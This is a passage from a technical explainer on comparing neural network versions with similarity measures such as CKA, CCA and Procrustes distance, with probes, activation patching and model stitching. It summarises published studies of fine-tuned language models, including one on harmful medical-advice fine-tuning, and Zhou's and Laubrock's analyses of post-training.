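| Rotate by 90° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Stretch first axis threefold | 0.78 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 100% | 100% |
| Delete second coordinate | 0.71 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 100% | 100% |
| Delete first coordinate | 0.71 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 50% | 50% |

(CCA stays at 1 after a deletion because it averages over only as many directions as the narrower representation has.)

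Similarity scores don't show how much usable information a representation keeps. A frozen probe can be useless even when CKA is perfect, and a representation with a CKA of 0.71 can keep the label intact or lose it completely. The four measures can't distinguish the last two rows because they don't use the labels. Checking whether a particular property survives also requires probing for it.

Cosine similarity can also miss changes if the activations aren't centred first. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of every point, in both the original and rotated sets, raises the average cosine from 0 to 0.99, because the shared offset dominates every vector and the rearrangement of the points barely affects the result.

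### Why CKA displaced CCA

CCA is invariant to stretching, which has some justification because the next layer can undo any invertible linear map by adjusting its weights. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that this invariance makes a measure useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 units, for example, some linear map will generally turn any set of activations into any other, so every pair of layers gets a perfect score. Two variants of CCA are meant to reduce this problem. SVCCA discards low-variance directions before running CCA, and PWCCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

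Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on ten convolutional image networks that differed only in their random initialization. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same position. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, 15.1% with the best version of SVCCA, 11.1% with PWCCA and at most 10.6% with plain CCA. On small transformers, every measure matched corresponding layers reasonably well, and one of the CCA scores did slightly better than linear CKA. The case for CKA over CCA is therefore weaker for language models than for the image networks.

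### Looking for a shift between layers

An investigator can look for a computation that has moved to a different layer by computing CKA between every layer of the old version and every layer of the new one. The scores form a matrix with old layers as rows and new layers as columns. If the layers still perform the same computations in the same places, the highest score in each row lies on the diagonal. If old layer 10 best matches new layer 12, and old layer 11 best matches new layer 13, the new version reaches those representations two layers later.

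The invented four-layer model from earlier shows this on a small scale. The answer was ready after layer 3 in version A, but only after layer 4 in version B, where further training had erased layer 3's contribution. These are the CKA scores between their residual streams over the four possible inputs:

| | B, layer 1 | B, layer 2 | B, layer 3 | B, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, layer 1 | **1.00** | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
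| A, layer 2 | 0.82 | **1.00** | **1.00** | 0.94 |
| A, layer 3 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.94 | **1.00** |
| A, layer 4 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.78 | **0.94** |

Layer 3 of A matches layer 4 of B perfectly, which reveals the delay that the linear probes did not detect. However, the diagonal score is 0.94, so the evidence for a shift is a gap of only 0.06, which noise could hide in a real model. In the last row, the similarity is lower because A's answer slot holds twice the product that B's holds, but this difference does not affect the answer.

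Layer 2 of A is equally similar to layers 2 and 3 of B, because B's layer 3 adds nothing. A program may report either layer as the match, so its choice is not evidence of a shift.

Real models have longer runs of near-identical layers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of an image network eight times and found that more than half of the network closely resembled the last layer. Probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, and the deeper network was less accurate than the original (91.9% against 94.1%). Some TabPFN models have blocks of similar layers too. The best match inside such a block is arbitrary, so it makes more sense to report every layer of the new version whose score is within sampling error of the best one. Comparing the old version's layers with each other shows in advance where the blocks are and how quickly similarity falls as layers get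 further apart.

Residual streams make the problem worse, since each layer passes on everything it received and adds a little. In a residual image network, Kornblith and colleagues found that the activations after each addition resembled one another, while those inside the blocks did not. An investigator can compare only what each layer adds, but this can be ambiguous too. In the invented model, layers 2, 3 and 4 of A and layers 2 and 4 of B all add the same product, though not to the same slots, so their updates would all match perfectly.

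### Versions with different depths

CKA can compare versions with different numbers of layers, but "no shift" then no longer means that layers with the same number match. When Kornblith and colleagues compared image networks of different depths, the deeper network's extra layers seemed to fall between the layers of the shallower one. If a release goes from 12 layers to 24 in this way, old layer 9 should match new layer 18, and a match at new layer 14 would mean that the representation now forms relatively earlier. Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fitted linear maps between two Qwen models.

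Developers could also keep the first 12 layers and put 12 new ones on top. Old layer 9 would then match new layer 9, and someone who expected layers to match by relative depth would wrongly report a large shift. It helps to draw lines on the matrix for equal layer number and equal relative depth, and to check which one the matches follow before interpreting departures from it.

### High-variance directions and outliers

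CKA weights each direction by its variance, and in both versions at once. Kornblith and colleagues make this explicit by writing it as

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the principal components of the two sets of activations, each written as a unit-length vector with one value per input, and λᵢ and μⱼ are proportional to their variances. Suppose a layer has one direction with variance 100 and 50 directions with variance 1. Deleting all 50 small directions removes a third of the total variance, but CKA between the layer's activations before and after the deletion is still 0.998. The squared Procrustes distance shows the change much more clearly, at 0.37.

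In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from a BERT layer, smallest first, until each similarity measure showed a bigger difference than it did between two BERTs pretrained from different random seeds. At the last layer, CKA reached this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the accuracy of a probe for the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, when probe accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, when probe accuracy was 75%.

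PWCCA, by contrast, was too sensitive to the random seed. It rated layer 7 of one BERT as less similar to layer 7 of a BERT trained from a different seed than to any other layer of its own network. Applied to a retrained version, it would mostly measure the effect of the new seed.

Ding and colleagues turned these checks into a general test. From a collection of BERT representations, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference. For every other representation, they calculated its distance from the reference and its shortfall in accuracy. If a measure is good, representations farther from the reference should generally have larger shortfalls. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations between distance and shortfall, where 1 means identical order.

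| What varied | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and number of deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, a test of misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
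| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical test | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance is never far behind the best measure, so it is worth reporting alongside CKA. The third row comes closest to a comparison of descendants. It covers 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds, whose accuracy on this part of HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues calculated the distances from ordinary sentence pairs, so activations on familiar inputs gave some indication of how the versions would behave on unfamiliar ones. The last two rows show that this doesn't always hold.

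A few unusual inputs can also lower CKA dramatically. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of activations with a copy in which some of the points had moved a long way in one direction. If only one of n points moves, CKA falls towards roughly

(1/n) · (‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √D

where x is the point's original vector and D is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. For a typical point among 10,000 inputs spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the limit is about 0.003, although 9,999 of the inputs haven't moved relative to one another.

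In an image network, Davari and colleagues shifted the representations of one group of images in a direction that a linear classifier ignores. CKA between the original and shifted representations dropped to nearly 0, even though the same classifier still got over 90% of the images right on both. Shifting a single image also lowered CKA, but it had to move much further. Checking for this takes little compute and involves removing the inputs with the longest activation vectors and computing CKA again.

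Davari and colleagues then retrained a network to imitate its own outputs while pushing its CKA scores towards a target. They could make all its layers look alike or all look different, and even produced a CKA matrix in the shape of a Christmas tree. Accuracy started at 85.9% and stayed between 85.3% and 85.7% throughout these linear CKA experiments. Nobody trains a foundation model this way, and they say they don't mean to cast doubt on all work that uses linear CKA. They do urge caution when the training procedure is unknown, such as with open-source pretrained models. People comparing published releases often don't know how the models were trained.

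When comparing more than two releases, shortfalls in CKA can't simply be added. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and the angle between the first and last versions is at most the sum of the angles between consecutive versions. If v1 and v2 score 0.95, and v2 and v3 do too, each pair is about 18 degrees apart, so v1 and v3 are at most about 36 degrees apart and must score at least about 0.80. Adding the shortfalls would wrongly give a minimum of 0.90. Procrustes distances (before squaring) can be added directly to limit the total drift, which makes them more convenient for a series of versions.

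### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two models can also look alike because the prompts fall into obvious groups. If half are English sentences and half are Python code, almost any network will separate them, so both models' similarity tables will show that split however else the models differ. Davari and colleagues found relatively high CKA between the early layers of a trained image network, a network that had memorised random labels, and an untrained network. Yet the filters in those layers looked completely different, and probes confirmed that the filters weren't equally useful.

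Kornblith and colleagues reported much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the set-up. An untrained network with the same architecture gives a baseline for a given set-up. In 2022, Cui and colleagues proposed a more direct correction, which uses regression to remove the part of the score explained by similarities between the inputs. Choosing prompts of similar length, language and format also helps.

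### Too few inputs and too many layers

CKA is biased upwards when the number of inputs is small relative to the width of the layer. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that it tends towards 1 even for random, unrelated matrices. This happens because YᵀX contains a product for every pair of units, which means millions of products in a wide layer. Each is a little above or below zero by chance, but squaring makes them all positive, so they add up instead of cancelling out. If the activations are pure noise spread evenly over d units, CKA for n inputs is about d / (n + d). With 4,096 units, 1,000 prompts give a CKA of 0.80, and it takes about 37,000 prompts to get below 0.1. Real activations vary in far fewer effective directions, so the bias is usually smaller, but a new version can still seem more similar to the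 old one just because it is wider.

Debiased CKA replaces the terms of the formula with estimates that average zero for unrelated activations, so the score can range from −1 to 1. Chun and colleagues published another such correction in 2025.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score s for the real data.
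2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input's old activations are paired with the new activations of some other input, and compute the score again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Take the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.81 becomes 0.21, while a perfect score stays at 1.

The same procedure handles a second bias, which comes from searching for the best match. The highest of many scores is higher than a typical one even if all of them are noise, and a deeper version has more layers to search. In simulations with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA between two models rose as the models got deeper. Calibrating each pair of layers separately didn't remove this bias. The calibration has to repeat the search for each shuffle, applying the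 same shuffle to every layer and recording the highest score, and then set the threshold from those maxima.

Earlier work found that language models become more similar to vision models as they improve, which some researchers took as evidence that networks converge on a shared representation of the world. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with these corrections on 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 captioned images. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure based on nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly represent the same inputs as neighbours, and they present this as a refinement of the earlier claim.

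Mutual k-nearest neighbours finds the k inputs closest to each input in each model and reports the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. For unrelated models compared on n inputs, the expected share is k / (n − 1), or about 0.01 with 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, however wide the layers are. CKNNA, which *RL's Razor* (2025) defines alongside ordinary CKA, applies the CKA formula but counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models.

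Local measures have drawbacks too. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models was stable with 10,000 images, while a version of CKA that emphasises small distances still varied slightly more with 30,000, so local scores depend more on which inputs the investigator chooses. In the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues, that local version of CKA found the right layer 80.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for linear CKA.

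Calibration tests only whether two models' similarity exceeds a threshold set for unrelated models, which is less than most version comparisons require. A model and its fine-tuned descendant will nearly always exceed that threshold. A calibrated score of 0.9 shows that the two are related, but not whether the missing 0.1 is more than measurement error or the ordinary variation between training seeds. The shuffling also assumes that inputs are interchangeable, so if the prompts include several paraphrases of each question, the shuffles have to account for those groups.

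### A language model before and after fine-tuning

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) used linear CKA to compare an instruction-tuned language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, with a copy they had fine-tuned with LoRA on harmful medical advice. The original model recommended urgent care in 29% of responses to 93 prompts about emergencies. The fine-tuned model did so significantly less often (95% confidence interval for the drop: 8.6 to 29 percentage points). A control model fine-tuned in the same way on correct advice showed no significant change.

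The researchers ran both versions on prompts asking for medical advice and computed CKA between corresponding layers. The early layers kept their structure, but the last three diverged, with the third from the end diverging most. Rewording the prompts gave almost the same pattern of CKA scores across layers (a correlation of 0.99), and so did repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds.

The residual stream carries every earlier change forward, so small differences spread evenly over the layers could build up towards the top without any one layer being special. That would usually make the last layer the most different, but here the gap peaks earlier, which suggests that accumulation alone doesn't explain it. The last layer may not be comparable with the others, though, if the software normalised its output, as Tsatsos noted that the Hugging Face library does for Qwen2 models.

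The high scores in the early layers may overstate how similar the two versions are. Ciaperoni and colleagues describe the scores as averages over prompts, which suggests that they computed CKA across the tokens of one prompt at a time. A short prompt has far fewer tokens than the model has dimensions, so CKA's bias towards 1 could hide modest changes. Using debiased CKA, or pooling the tokens of all the prompts into one matrix, would reduce this bias. Ciaperoni and colleagues also compared each layer only with its counterpart, which can locate a difference but can't show whether a computation moved to another layer.

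CKA also cannot show that the divergent layer caused the worse advice, as Ciaperoni and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore copied the original model's activations at the third-to-last layer into the fine-tuned model while it wrote its answers. This raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points. Copying activations at the third layer instead produced no significant recovery.

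## Removing layers and exchanging them between versions

Ciaperoni and colleagues linked the worse medical advice to a late layer by copying activations from one version into the other. Probes and similarity scores can't provide this kind of evidence because they don't change the computation.

Investigators usually remove or exchange parts of two versions' computation in one of three ways. A knockout disables a layer or component of one version to test whether that version depends on it. Activation patching copies activations from one version into the other while it runs, to test whether this also transfers a difference in behaviour. Model stitching feeds the output of one version's lower layers into the other's upper layers to test whether the two parts are compatible.

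### From image networks to language models

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 for image networks. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) developed it into a way of comparing trained networks. The method freezes two networks, A and B, and trains a simple layer to connect A's bottom layers to B's top layers. If the combined network performs about as well as B, A's bottom layers must supply the information B's top layers use, apart from any translation the connecting layer has learned. A linear connecting layer can rotate, stretch and reorder coordinates, so the method also works on a retrained version.

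Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching reveals aspects of representations that CKA cannot. In the four-point example from the previous section, deleting either coordinate gave a CKA of 0.71, even though only one of them carried the label. Stitching distinguishes the two deletions if the upper layers need the label. Accuracy drops to chance when the label coordinate is deleted, because no linear layer can restore the label, and stays at 100% when the other coordinate is deleted.

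They also found that networks trained in the usual way can typically be stitched to one another. A successful stitch between a release and its retrained successor is therefore expected and is weak evidence that the two compute their answers in the same way, while a failed stitch would be more informative.

A descendant shares its parent's coordinates, so activations can pass between the two without a connecting layer. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used this to study why training on arithmetic makes a language model better at tracking which object is in which box. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes and end with a phrase like "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completes 66% of them correctly. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, which were both trained from Llama-7B on the same arithmetic data, the first with LoRA and the second without, complete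 82% correctly.

The researchers first looked for the attention heads that Llama-7B uses for this task. (An attention layer contains several heads, each of which separately selects the tokens it reads from.) They found 72, then disabled all the others by replacing each head's output with its average. Llama-7B still got 66% right. With the same 72 heads and no adjustment, Goat-7B got 73% and FLoat-7B 72%, while random sets of the same size scored about 0% to 1%. The fine-tuned versions evidently still rely mainly on the heads that the base model uses, but need others for the last 9 or 10 points. A new search in each of them found 175 heads, including most of the original 72.

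Prakash and colleagues ran a fine-tuned version and the base model, Llama-7B, on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned version into the base model. Copying the heads that fetch the name of the correct object raised the base model's performance to the level of the fine-tuned versions. Copying the heads that pass on the object's position in the list also improved it considerably. The base model could use these activations even though, as the researchers note, fine-tuning could have changed their directions or scale.

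They conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism, at least for this task and these models. But the experiment doesn't show that the fetching heads themselves improved. These heads act last, so their outputs in Goat-7B depend on its earlier layers, and copying those outputs also copies the effects of any improvements there. Measuring the fetching heads' own contribution requires running Goat-7B's heads on Llama-7B's earlier activations.

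### What each intervention establishes

Two common ways to knock out a layer are skipping it, so that hₖ₊₁ = hₖ, and mean ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its average over many inputs, as Prakash and colleagues did with heads. The two methods can give different results. Suppose one slot of the residual stream already holds the answer, +1 or −1. A layer adds 5 to the slot for every input, and the readout returns +1 if the total is above 5 and −1 otherwise. Skipping the layer always leaves the slot below 5, so accuracy falls to 50%, even though the layer's output carries no information about the input. Mean ablation still adds 5, so accuracy stays at 100%.

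Removing one layer at a time also misses backups. In version A of the invented four-layer model, removing layer 2 or layer 3 alone does no harm, because either can supply the product of the two inputs, but removing both reduces accuracy to chance. Prakash and colleagues allowed for this by measuring what each head contributes when certain other heads are already disabled. They started with 90 heads and dropped the 18 that contributed less than 1%.

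In the same model, layers 2 and 4 became indispensable in version B, although the further training altered neither of them and only erased layer 3's contribution. If knocking out a layer does more damage in the newer version, that version depends more on the layer, but training may not have changed the layer itself.

Stitching finds the altered layer in this case. Every hybrid of A and B gets all the answers right, so accuracy doesn't help. But the number in the answer slot ends up as ±2 in A and ±1 in B, and the hybrids show where this difference comes from:

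| Layers from A (the rest from B) | None | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the number in the answer slot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The size changes as soon as the hybrid includes A's layer 3. Patching can locate the change more precisely. Copying only A's answer slot into B after layer 3 also raises the size to 2, whereas copying only the scratch slot has no effect.

Laubrock points out that stitching without a connecting layer is the same operation as patching the entire residual stream at one layer, at every token position. Agreement between the two methods is therefore not independent confirmation. The table lists the conclusions that a clear result from each method supports.

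| Method | A clear result shows that | It leaves open | Suitable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | this version depends on the layer | whether training changed the layer | any |
| Patching | these activations carry the difference between the versions | which earlier layer produced it | descendants |
| Stitching with a trained connecting layer | the lower layers supply what the upper layers need | whether the versions share coordinates | any |
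| Stitching without one | the halves work together as they are | whether they do so in the same way as in the originals | descendants |

Because knockouts need no shared coordinates, they suit retrained versions such as the releases of Mitra and TabPFN, which the next section compares.

### Whether a late change works without the earlier one

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) separates changes in late layers from changes in earlier ones. The method needs a base model, a descendant with the same architecture, and a boundary between two layers. U is the residual stream that arrives at the boundary, and L is the stack of layers above it. Each can come from the base (B) or the descendant (D), which gives four combinations, called cells.

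To get something to measure, Zhou lets both versions continue the same plain prompt, always taking the most likely token, until they first disagree. Call the descendant's choice t⁺ and the base model's choice t⁻. Each cell then processes the full text up to that point and yields a margin:

Y(U, L) = logit of t⁺ − logit of t⁻

All four cells use the descendant's final normalisation and output matrix, so these can't cause a difference between them. The effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's is

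Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B) after the base model's earlier computation, and

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) after the descendant's.

The interaction is C = Δ_D − Δ_B.

Two invented cases show what C measures. Suppose fine-tuning makes the late layers raise the logit of "Sure" by 3 regardless of their input. Then Δ_B and Δ_D are both 3, and C is 0. Now suppose instead that fine-tuning makes an early layer set a marker when the prompt is a request, and makes the late layers raise the logit by 3 only if the marker is present. The base model never sets the marker, so Δ_B is 0, Δ_D is 3 and C is 3. Measuring only the descendant would give an effect of 3 in both cases.

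Writing out all the terms gives

C = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_D) + Y(U_B, L_B).

The formula for C is symmetric in the early and late changes. A positive C therefore means that their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, and we could describe either change as depending on the other. The total difference in margin between the two versions is Δ_B + E_B + C, where E_B = Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_B) is the effect of the early change alone. Because E_B is a separate term, C can be zero even if the early layers have changed a great deal.

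Zhou applied the method to five base models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions, using 600 prompts and placing the boundary at about 60% of the depth. On average, the late layers of the instruction-tuned versions moved the margin by 2.439 logits when they received their own model's state and by 0.759 logits, about 31% as much, when they received the base model's state. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 1.680 logits (95% confidence interval 1.603 to 1.757), which multiplies the odds of t⁺ against t⁻ by about 5.4.

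The interaction was positive in every pair, ranging from 1.253 for Llama-3.1-8B to 2.534 for Mistral-7B. It was also positive at every boundary tested, from 40% of the depth upwards, though it shrank to 0.340 when the late part was only the final layer. The confidence interval covers variation between prompts, not between models, so it can't be used to predict the result for a sixth pair.

These figures describe the tokens where two versions first disagree, not typical tokens. At later disagreements chosen at random, the interaction was only 56% as large. The versions also received the prompts without the chat template that instruction-tuned models normally receive. However, when Zhou had each version generate its own text and then scored the disagreements along it, the interaction was still about 1.5 logits in both cases.

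### Seven descendants of one base model

Differences between the five pairs could come from their architectures or base models, so Zhou also compared seven published descendants of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts, with the boundary at layer 19 of 32. Four are Meta's Instruct version, Hermes-3, DeepSeek's R1 distillation and OpenMath2, a mathematics model. The other three are checkpoints of Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after preference training (DPO) and at the end of post-training.

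| Descendant | Interaction (logits) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
| Tulu, after SFT | 0.46 | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| R1 distillation | 1.39 | 1.27 to 1.51 |
| Meta Instruct | 1.57 | 1.45 to 1.69 |
| Hermes-3 | 1.65 | 1.56 to 1.74 |
| Tulu, after DPO | 1.73 | 1.64 to 1.83 |
| Tulu, final | 2.20 | 2.09 to 2.32 |

The spread is far larger than the sampling error, and neither the architecture nor the starting weights can explain it. The descendants differ in their data, training objectives and amount of training, and Zhou doesn't attribute the increases along the Tulu series to particular stages. The measurement also differs slightly between descendants, because each one first disagrees with the base model at its own place in the text and over its own pair of tokens. The choice of prompts affects the result too. Meta Instruct's interaction is 1.57 here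 but was 1.25 on the 600 prompts of the five-pair comparison.

Further training doesn't always create an interaction. Zhou trained two more descendants, one on ordinary code and one on biomedical text. Both improved at predicting unseen text from their field, yet their interactions on the 1,400 general prompts were −0.002 and +0.018. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction rose to 0.283. A value near zero may therefore only mean that the prompts didn't test what the model had learned.

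OpenMath2 is the most surprising case, because its late layers changed a lot. On mathematics prompts, these layers moved the margin by 3.43 logits when given the base model's state and by 3.28 when given OpenMath2's own. The interaction is −0.15, with a confidence interval that includes zero. So the late layers push the output towards OpenMath2's mathematical continuations about as strongly when their input comes from a model without the fine-tuning as when it comes from OpenMath2 itself.

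Zhou suggests that the base model's earlier layers may already supply useful candidates for a mathematical continuation, so fine-tuning can work by changing how the late layers use them. General instruction training may require earlier layers to determine the kind of response from the context before the late layers can produce it. Zhou's explanation fits the finding that an unmodified Llama-7B could use activations from versions trained on arithmetic, though that experiment moved activations in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model to the base.

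This explanation remains a hypothesis for OpenMath2, which differs from the other descendants in many ways, but Zhou's controlled experiment with familiar and newly invented cues supports it. On the general prompts, the interaction is clearly negative, meaning that the late layers have more effect when they start from the base state than when they start from OpenMath2's own. The hypothesis doesn't explain this result by itself.

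### Layers and prompt positions in Laubrock's study

Zhou exchanged the residual stream at all token positions together. Laubrock also exchanged it at selected positions, to find out whether post-training changes how a model represents a text or how it uses that representation to answer a question. Laubrock's study covers six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. In the main task, a model reads a German text and judges whether a human or an AI wrote it. The texts are 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

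Laubrock scores the answers with d′, the measure that Tsatsos used for probes, computed from how strongly the model prefers "AI" to "human" for each text. Zero is chance, and a negative value means that the model's preference for "AI" is stronger on human texts than on AI texts. Probes and simple classifiers based on word frequencies both separated the two classes well. The probes' median d′ was 1.35 on the chats and higher on the other texts. The models' own answers were often near chance or below it. On identical prompts, post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), but d′ fell with all three wordings of the prompt in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and type of text.

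Results on a second task, which used public data, moved in the opposite direction. The models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on all six base models separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but four of the models made errors in their own answers. OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus 1.5 scored −0.88, so Apertus mostly ranked false statements as truer than true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 scored 3.36 and Apertus scored 4.54, the highest value possible with that number of statements. Post-training also raised Gemma 3 4B from 0.06 to 3.46 and Gemma 3 12B from 1.97 to 4.54.

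#### Frozen probes on the text and at the answer

To see whether the representation had changed, Laubrock trained a probe on each version and tested it on the other. Laubrock standardised each version's activations separately, so that an overall shift or rescaling couldn't make a probe fail. On the authorship texts, probes that used the average activation over the text itself transferred with little loss, at most 0.15 d′ on average at any depth. Much of this evidence is weak because the probes for textbook summaries and newspaper segments often reached the maximum score, which could hide a small loss. But on the chats, where scores had room to fall, the largest loss for any model was only 0.16 d′.

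At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, the loss instead grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 d′ in the upper third of the network. Refit probes showed that the information was mostly still present there, though in four of the six model families it had become harder to decode for at least one type of text. Whether a probe still works after post-training therefore also depends on the token position, which is easy to overlook when a study saves only the last one.

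#### Stitching the base and fine-tuned versions

For OLMo 2 and Apertus, the developers published a checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning, and most of the change in these tasks had happened by then. Laubrock stitched the base and fine-tuned versions together at different layers. Both models have 32 layers. The authorship rows in the table are for textbook summaries. The negation rows are for 300 pairs of statements, for which the maximum d′ is 4.15.

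| Task and model | Base | Fine-tuned | Hybrid | d′ of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, Apertus | 0.43 | −0.04 | Base layers 1–8, fine-tuned above | 0.59 |
| Authorship, Apertus | 0.43 | −0.04 | Fine-tuned layers 1–8, base above | −0.50 |
| Authorship, OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | Base layers 1–16, fine-tuned above | −0.01 |
| Authorship, OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | Fine-tuned layers 1–6, base above | −0.48 |
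| Negation, Apertus | −0.87 | 4.15 | Base layers 1–8, fine-tuned above | 4.15 |
| Negation, Apertus | −0.87 | 4.15 | Base layers 1–16, fine-tuned above | −0.94 |
| Negation, OLMo 2 | 0.63 | 3.20 | Base layers 1–8, fine-tuned above | 3.76 |
| Negation, OLMo 2 | 0.63 | 3.20 | Base layers 1–16, fine-tuned above | 0.38 |

The lower layers determine the authorship result. A few fine-tuned layers at the bottom are enough to spoil the judgments, and base layers there are enough to restore them. The improvement on negation survives when the first 8 layers come from the base model but disappears when the first 16 do, so the important changes are mainly in layers 9 to 16. The authorship result is less secure, because on the chats, early base layers removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning, but the first 8 fine-tuned layers didn't produce it.

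Neither location matches the usual finding that fine-tuning BERT mainly changes the top layers. The results can still be consistent, because a small change in a low layer can grow as it passes through later layers. Similarity scores would then show the largest difference near the top, while stitching would identify the low layers whose changed weights caused it.

#### Patching the text, the question and the answer cue

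A token in a language model can draw only on tokens before it. The authorship prompts put the text first, then the question and a cue for the answer, so information about the text has to reach the answer through the tokens after the text. Laubrock exchanged the activations of each part of the prompt separately between the two models. After layer 16, exchanging the text's activations had almost no effect on either model, while exchanging the activations of the later tokens transferred the whole difference between the models or more. For example, the fine-tuned Apertus rose from −0.04 to 0.41 when given the base model's activations for the later tokens, close to the base model's own 0.43.

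In Apertus, copying the text's activations from the fine-tuned version into the base model transferred between 22% and 46% of the difference between the two versions at layers up to 12. In OLMo 2, this transferred none of the difference at any layer. In both models, the instruction before the text contributed in the lower layers.

For negated statements, the activations of the statement itself played a larger role, most clearly in OLMo 2. Copying only these activations from the fine-tuned version into the base model after layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. By layer 16, this share had fallen to 33%, while the share for the tokens after the statement had risen to 97%, as expected if later tokens pick up the improved information as it moves through the network. Laubrock repeated the test with the statement placed before the question, so that the question could not affect the statement's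 activations. Copying these activations at layer 12 still transferred 75% of the improvement. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, not just how it answers questions about one.

The other three models differed from OLMo 2. The statement's activations transferred at most 23% of the improvement in Apertus, 45% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. The Gemma figures are less reliable, because the base models put only 26% and 19% of their probability on the two permitted answers. In all four models, the tokens after the statement carried the improvement from about the middle of the network onwards.

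The results support Laubrock's view that post-training largely changes how a model uses what it represents, with OLMo 2's negation as the clearest exception. But patching can't fully separate changes in what a model represents from changes in how the model uses it. By layer 16, the activations of the tokens after the text already contain information from the text, so copying them also copies that information. Replacing the text's activations at layer 16 doesn't change what was passed to later tokens in the layers below. Exchanging the text's activations at every layer up to that point would be a better test, but Laubrock did not run it. Laubrock took up why the two judgments changed in opposite directions, which is a question about the training data, in a separate training study.

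### Hybrids that behave like neither version

All of these methods put a network into states it would not reach on its own. The upper layers of a hybrid receive activations they never encountered in training, as do the layers after a removed one. An intervention could damage the computation, or cause the network to compute the answer in a way that neither version normally does. The effect would then be real but reveal little about how either version works.

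This concern is weakest for the patching experiment on entity tracking. The patches raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, the level of the version that supplied the activations, whereas damage would probably have lowered it. Guessing gets 14% on this task, so a disrupted network would be unlikely to reach 82% by chance.

Laubrock's authorship hybrids are more troubling because several scored outside the range of the two versions they combined. Apertus scored 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. A hybrid with eight fine-tuned layers below base layers scored −0.50, and one with a single fine-tuned layer at the bottom scored 0.73, better than either version. Laubrock tested 18 hybrids of each model on the textbook summaries, and six of those built from Apertus and four of those built from OLMo 2 were reliably outside the range.

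Some checks gave good results. All the hybrids still predicted ordinary text fluently, and those stitched at the very bottom or top behaved almost exactly like the unmodified versions. CKA between the base and fine-tuned models' activations on the texts was at least 0.97, but Laubrock warns that this is weak evidence. With 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions, the noise formula from the previous section gives 0.94 even for unrelated activations.

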